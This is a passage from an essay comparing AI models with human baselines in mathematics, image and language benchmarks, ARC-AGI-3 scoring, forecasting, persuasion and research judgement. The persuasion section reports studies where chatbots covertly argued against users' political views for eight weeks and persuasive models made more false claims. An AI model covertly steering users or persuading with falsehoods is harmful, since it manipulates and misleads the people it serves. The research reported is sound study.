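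De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math* that Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison fits the scale of the search, but Deep Blue did not write its reasoning in a language that its opponents also used. A model that succeeds through memory and speed, as Deep Blue did, has still gone beyond what people had achieved. How it succeeded matters more to the question of whether models think like people.

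A finished proof is weak evidence of how it was found, just as the printed sum doesn't show whether it came from the carrying box or the counting box. Claude also wrote an account of how it found its bound, but such accounts can be wrong, as a Claude model's account of how it added 36 and 59 was. The long written record of Claude's attempts at the bound is better evidence, because later steps depended on the earlier text.

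The models' mistakes suggest that they differ from people. Johannes Schmitt of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich observed that models produce subtle and original ideas but also make basic errors that almost no trained mathematician would make. Other behaviour seems to come from human writing. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problem as easier. Encouragement helped both AlphaEvolve and Claude. Anthropic suggests that Claude had learned from its training text how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. If so, imitating that text made Claude less likely to try problems it was able to solve.

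### Schneier and Rafi on what was missing

In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi argued in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". They sorted the results up to then into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. They thought an expert in algebraic number theory who set out to disprove the unit distance conjecture would probably have succeeded, but such experts had no particular reason to try. No model had yet built a substantial new theory to solve a problem, though they expected that to change, probably sooner rather than later.

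Schneier and Rafi cite two other essays from that month in support of a less gloomy outlook than many mathematicians had: Gowers's *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* and *The End of Mathematics* by Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes Litt as "broadly optimistic that mathematics will survive and flourish" if mathematicians reform their institutions. Litt also has a high opinion of the models, and had already written after the February test that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer".

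Later results make Schneier and Rafi's overall comparison hard to defend. The Navier–Stokes proof came eleven days after Schneier posted the essay. Their explanation for the unit distance result can't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because the best-suited experts had worked on it for generations. In July, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had said that models couldn't yet produce a delicate 150-page proof because they filled gaps with plausible-sounding text. Lean rejects such gaps, and four months later it accepted a proof with hundreds of thousands of lemmas.

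Their narrower point about new theories has held up better. The Navier–Stokes proof followed a human strategy, and the Riemann proof adapts Stepanov's method with tools from across number theory. The chain of theta lifts may be the start of a new theory, but mathematicians cannot judge that until they understand the proof. Experienced mathematicians also mostly combine known ideas, so a lack of new theories would not by itself put the models below them.

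Proving theorems is also only part of mathematics. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a common view among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and that they lose value as one when a machine can produce them without it. Buzzard said in July that machines were "abysmal" at asking questions, because theirs were boring or had obvious answers. In late 2025, five mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve for large values of a quantity connected with the ways to shuffle a deck of cards, and it wrote a program that found them. When they studied the program, they noticed that it was building enormous higher-dimensional cubes, a structure that they hadn't asked for and that had gone unnoticed for 50 years.

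## Tasks where a human-level limit is still argued, and scales that stop there, 2015 to 2026

Most tests of AI come with a human score, and whether a machine seems to have passed people or stopped at their level depends partly on how researchers obtained that score. An exception is proving the Riemann hypothesis, which has no human score because every attempt in more than 160 years has failed.

### The person behind ImageNet's human score

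The usual human score for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford University. He practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 more. He could make five guesses for each picture, and it counted as an error only if all five were wrong. His error rate was 5.1%. A second volunteer, who practised less and labelled only 258 pictures, had an error rate of 12%. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues reported both figures in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015), but people came to call 5.1% human performance.

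In February 2015 a Microsoft team announced a network with an error rate of 4.94%, which was 0.16 percentage points lower than Karpathy's. That gap is too small to mean much, since his rate could easily have been a point higher or lower on a different 1,500 pictures. It also doesn't show that the network could see better than a person, because more than a hundred of the categories are dog breeds, which most people never learn and the network had learned from hundreds of examples each.

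Still, by December Microsoft had reduced the error rate below 5%, to 3.57%. Errors in the labels set a more lasting limit on scores. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong, so a network that recognised every image correctly could still have some of its answers marked wrong.

### SuperGLUE and the vote of five

SuperGLUE, released in 2019, combined eight tests of language understanding, such as answering questions about a passage or working out what a pronoun refers to. Its human score was 89.8. For several of the tests, the organisers paid five online workers to answer each of 100 questions and counted the majority's answer as the human one. This raises the human score above what a typical worker would get, for the same reason that voting helped the chess models trained on weak players. If five workers are each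 right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time.

Microsoft's DeBERTa model scored 90.3 in January 2021, and by late 2022 the best score was 91.3. This apparent plateau just above the human level could be a limit of the scale, because people supplied many of the reference answers and a model gets no credit for being right where they were wrong.

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) found that people in such comparisons had often answered only a small sample of the questions that the models answered, that some reference answers were wrong, and that researchers often gave few details of who the people were or what they were paid. Careless or badly paid workers make the human score too low, but taking a majority vote makes it higher than most individuals could manage.

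Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* and found many of the same weaknesses. They recommend choosing participants to represent a stated population, testing enough of them, and giving people and models the same questions and comparable instructions. Without these steps, a model described as "better than humans" may only have outperformed the people who happened to be available.

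### What "100% human" means in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games that tests how efficiently a player learns, has a much more careful human baseline. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. Its launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

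The foundation paid more than 450 members of the public to come to a testing centre in San Francisco and play games they had never seen. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. For each level, it used the median number of actions among the people who completed it as the human baseline. With an even number of people, it used the higher of the two middle counts, so the baseline is the third-lowest count whether four or five people completed the level.

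ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which is true of the group but not of a typical member. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. Each level's baseline reflects only the people who completed that level, so it describes a typical successful player.

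The two earlier versions of the test, which use static puzzles, also had a human score of 100%. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain that only two people tested the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The two scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) report that individuals averaged about 60% on ARC-AGI-2, although a panel could solve all of it. A model that scores 80% on ARC-AGI-2 therefore does much better than the average person tested, even though it is well short of the 100% "human" score.

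ARC-AGI-1 also shows how scores look when models reach the top of a test. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores up to November 2026, has ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at exactly 98.5%. This tie probably reflects a limit of the task, because one or two of the remaining puzzles are ambiguous or have a faulty answer. Models of such different strength are unlikely to have all reached the limits of their own intelligence at the same score.

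### Squared scores and a cap

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't only record whether a model wins. Each level that the model completes gets this score:

level score = (human actions / machine actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The launch paper explains that the ratio is squared to penalise systems that try actions blindly until something works. But squaring also gives partial success a very low score. A model that finished every level with three times as many actions as the baseline would score only 11%.

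The maximum has the opposite effect at the top of the scale. A model that needs five actions where the baseline is ten would score 400% by the formula, but the maximum limits its score to 115%. A model reaches that limit once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and further improvement does not raise its score.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* then combines the levels of a game, giving more weight to later ones. In a game of five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first. A model that completes only the first four can't score more than 10/15, or 67%, however efficiently it plays. Neither a game score nor the total can exceed 100%, so the extra 15% on a level can only make up for weaker play on other levels. For example, a model with 115% on each of the first four levels could use nearly a fifth more actions than the baseline on the last one and still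 get 100% for the game.

ARC Prize caps the score for each level because a model that found a two-action shortcut through a 20-action level would otherwise score 10,000% there, which would outweigh its scores on all the other levels. The foundation originally compared models with the second-best player on each level and capped the level score at 100%. It changed both rules because one lucky human run could set the baseline, and because a player who was far ahead on most levels could lose marks for a single poor one.

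momom2, a commenter on an online forum, objected that the metric ensures high human scores, punishes anything below them and prevents the measurement of superhuman performance. The complaint about measurement is correct, at least for the headline score. ARC Prize does record the action counts themselves, though, and these have no upper limit on efficiency.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

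When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

A model's results depended heavily on its harness, the software that controls what the model sees and what it can remember from one move to the next. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness had limited GPT-5.6's performance. The company let the model keep its reasoning between moves and summarised long histories to fit its context. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with these settings.

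ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the memory features that each company built for its own model.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
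| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for September come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the later ones come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's list doesn't include the setup used for Fable's 97.7%, but the score is too high to have come from the standard setup.

The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, but the adapted one is arguably fairer for comparing models with people. People playing the games remember what they were just thinking, and the participants in San Francisco didn't have to rely on written notes. On that view, the gap between the two columns mostly reflects restricted memory rather than a limit on what the models can learn.

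Zeng, Wang and colleagues extended this approach in *Schema* (2026) with a harness that has the model write its understanding of a game as a computer program. The harness checks the program against every move so far, uses it to search for a plan, and carries out the plan until a prediction fails. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% on the public games in an ordinary coding harness and 99.2% in this one, where it used 57% as many actions in total as the human baseline. Part of the advantage comes from rehearsing inside the program, because the scoring counts only moves in the game itself. Writing programs also helped, as a different model's score on the ten hardest games fell from 72.9% to 58.8% when it recorded its understanding in ordinary prose instead.

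In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The 100% score understates this advantage, since a level finished with that average saving would earn about 430% by the formula. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models learned to finish the games, but acknowledged in September that it had not.

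This doesn't make Astra superhuman in the strict sense, because the baseline is the median successful player, not the best one. The scoring rule also doesn't penalize thinking, though thinking adds to the cost of a run. The best run cost about $340 a game, whereas people were paid about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

The results also bear on a view Towell attributes to Chollet, that people already learn from experience almost as efficiently as possible. The number of actions someone needs in a new game roughly measures this efficiency. If a model can succeed with half as many actions as a typical successful player, that player is not close to the limit in these games. However, the count leaves out the model's training, so the model could still need much more experience than a person overall.

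### Forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think few real-world tasks leave AI as much room to outperform people as chess does. They expected that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. For forecasting, they meant teams of people in particular, perhaps with simple automated tools.

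The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, for which lower is better:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and nothing anyone could know beforehand would make it more predictable. The best forecast is 90%, which scores 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 the other time, for an average of 0.09. No intelligence could improve on that average, because the limit comes from the task itself. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect predicting that good human forecasters are already near this limit.

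Nobody knows the true probabilities of the events being forecast, so the best evidence of how close forecasters are to the limit of accuracy comes from looking for one who does better. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing contest that includes superforecasters, who have a record of unusual accuracy. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for question difficulty. It estimated from the trend that models would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

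Systems built for forecasting had done better than the models alone. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, in which hundreds of entrants forecast 60 events. In November 2025 the investment firm Bridgewater reported in *AIA Forecaster* that its system, which searches for news and combines several forecasts, had matched the superforecasters on a set of ForecastBench questions. The system's forecasts were worse than the consensus of prediction markets on a harder set, but the average of the two was more accurate than the market consensus alone.

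That last result is the most relevant to whether human performance is a limit. If the market's forecast had already reflected everything there was to know, adding another forecaster could not have improved it. So the crowd of human traders, one of the strongest human baselines available, was not at the limit of the task.

The improvement may still be small, in which case Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that AI will not "meaningfully" outperform people. ForecastBench only partly tests their claim, because half of its questions concern series such as prices and temperatures rather than politics. These contests also all predate the much stronger models of 2026, so they can't show that people still lead. They suggest that the task itself limits forecasting accuracy at some level above the best human forecasters, but nobody has yet measured how far above.

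### Persuasion

The evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's other example, persuasion, is stronger. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

These are strong human baselines, because the people persuade others for a living or have won competitions at it. The nearly threefold difference leaves little doubt that it was possible to do better than they did. But the comparison doesn't quite match Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because giving to charity isn't clearly against people's interests. It costs money, but many people are glad to have given. Persuading someone to hand over their savings to a swindler might be much harder for both people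 and machines.

The advantage probably comes partly from knowledge. Hackenburg and another team had found in a 2025 *Science* study that models were most persuasive about politics when they filled their messages with factual claims, although the most persuasive models also made more false ones. A model can produce relevant facts on hundreds of subjects within seconds, whereas a debate champion has to remember them. This advantage in memory and speed need not involve any deeper understanding of the listener.

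*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people who used a chatbot. Whenever an economic policy chosen for the study came up, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

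The covert experiment had no human baseline, so its result can't show that AI persuasion stops at the human level. A friend who occasionally slipped in a remark about economic policy over eight weeks might have had just as little effect. The large difference between the two conditions suggests that persuasion depends on how much argument people hear, since the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. Persuasion must have some limit, because a person who already agrees completely can't be persuaded any further and others will refuse whatever anyone says, but expert human persuaders had evidently not reached it.

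### Tasks on which people led in 2026

In August 2026 people were still ahead of AI models on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. Each state of a game is a short string of letters, numbers and symbols, and the player has only a few lives to discover the rules. According to Zeng and colleagues, the strongest model won 71.4% of the games, and only 40% on the two hardest tiers, while at least one person had solved every game at the first attempt.

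As with ARC-AGI-3, this compares a single model with the best result from a group of people. The human lead also shrank quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, won 19 of the 21 public games with a basic harness at its highest setting, and all 21 with the program-writing harness. On MazeBench, another test, which requires exploration over tens of thousands of moves, Astra with the program-writing harness matched the median of the top 50 human players, so about half of those players did at least as well as the model. Neither result is evidence of a limit at the human level, since changing the model or harness raised the score.

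Models still appear to be worse than people at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asking which proposal in each pair was better and comparing the answers with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the researchers' estimate of 77% for people.

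With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the best model may have been doing little more than guessing. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between that model and people. The gap remained when Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two of them scored near chance and one scored below it. The score below 50% could be bad luck, or the model could have consistently preferred a quality the experts disliked.

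By then models had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, so they did not lack general reasoning ability. A plausible explanation for the limit is how they were trained. No program can check the merit of a research proposal, which may take years to become clear, and experts seldom write down why they rejected one. If this explanation is right, the limit comes from current training methods and examples, and better feedback could remove it.

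TASTE's scale also has a limit, though models still score too far below it for it to matter. The experts' labels are the answer key, so a judge better than the experts at predicting which projects will succeed would lose a mark each time it disagreed with them. People are expected to agree with the key only 77% of the time, so there is a lot of room for disagreement. Finding out who judges best would require funding both proposals in each pair and comparing the results a few years later.
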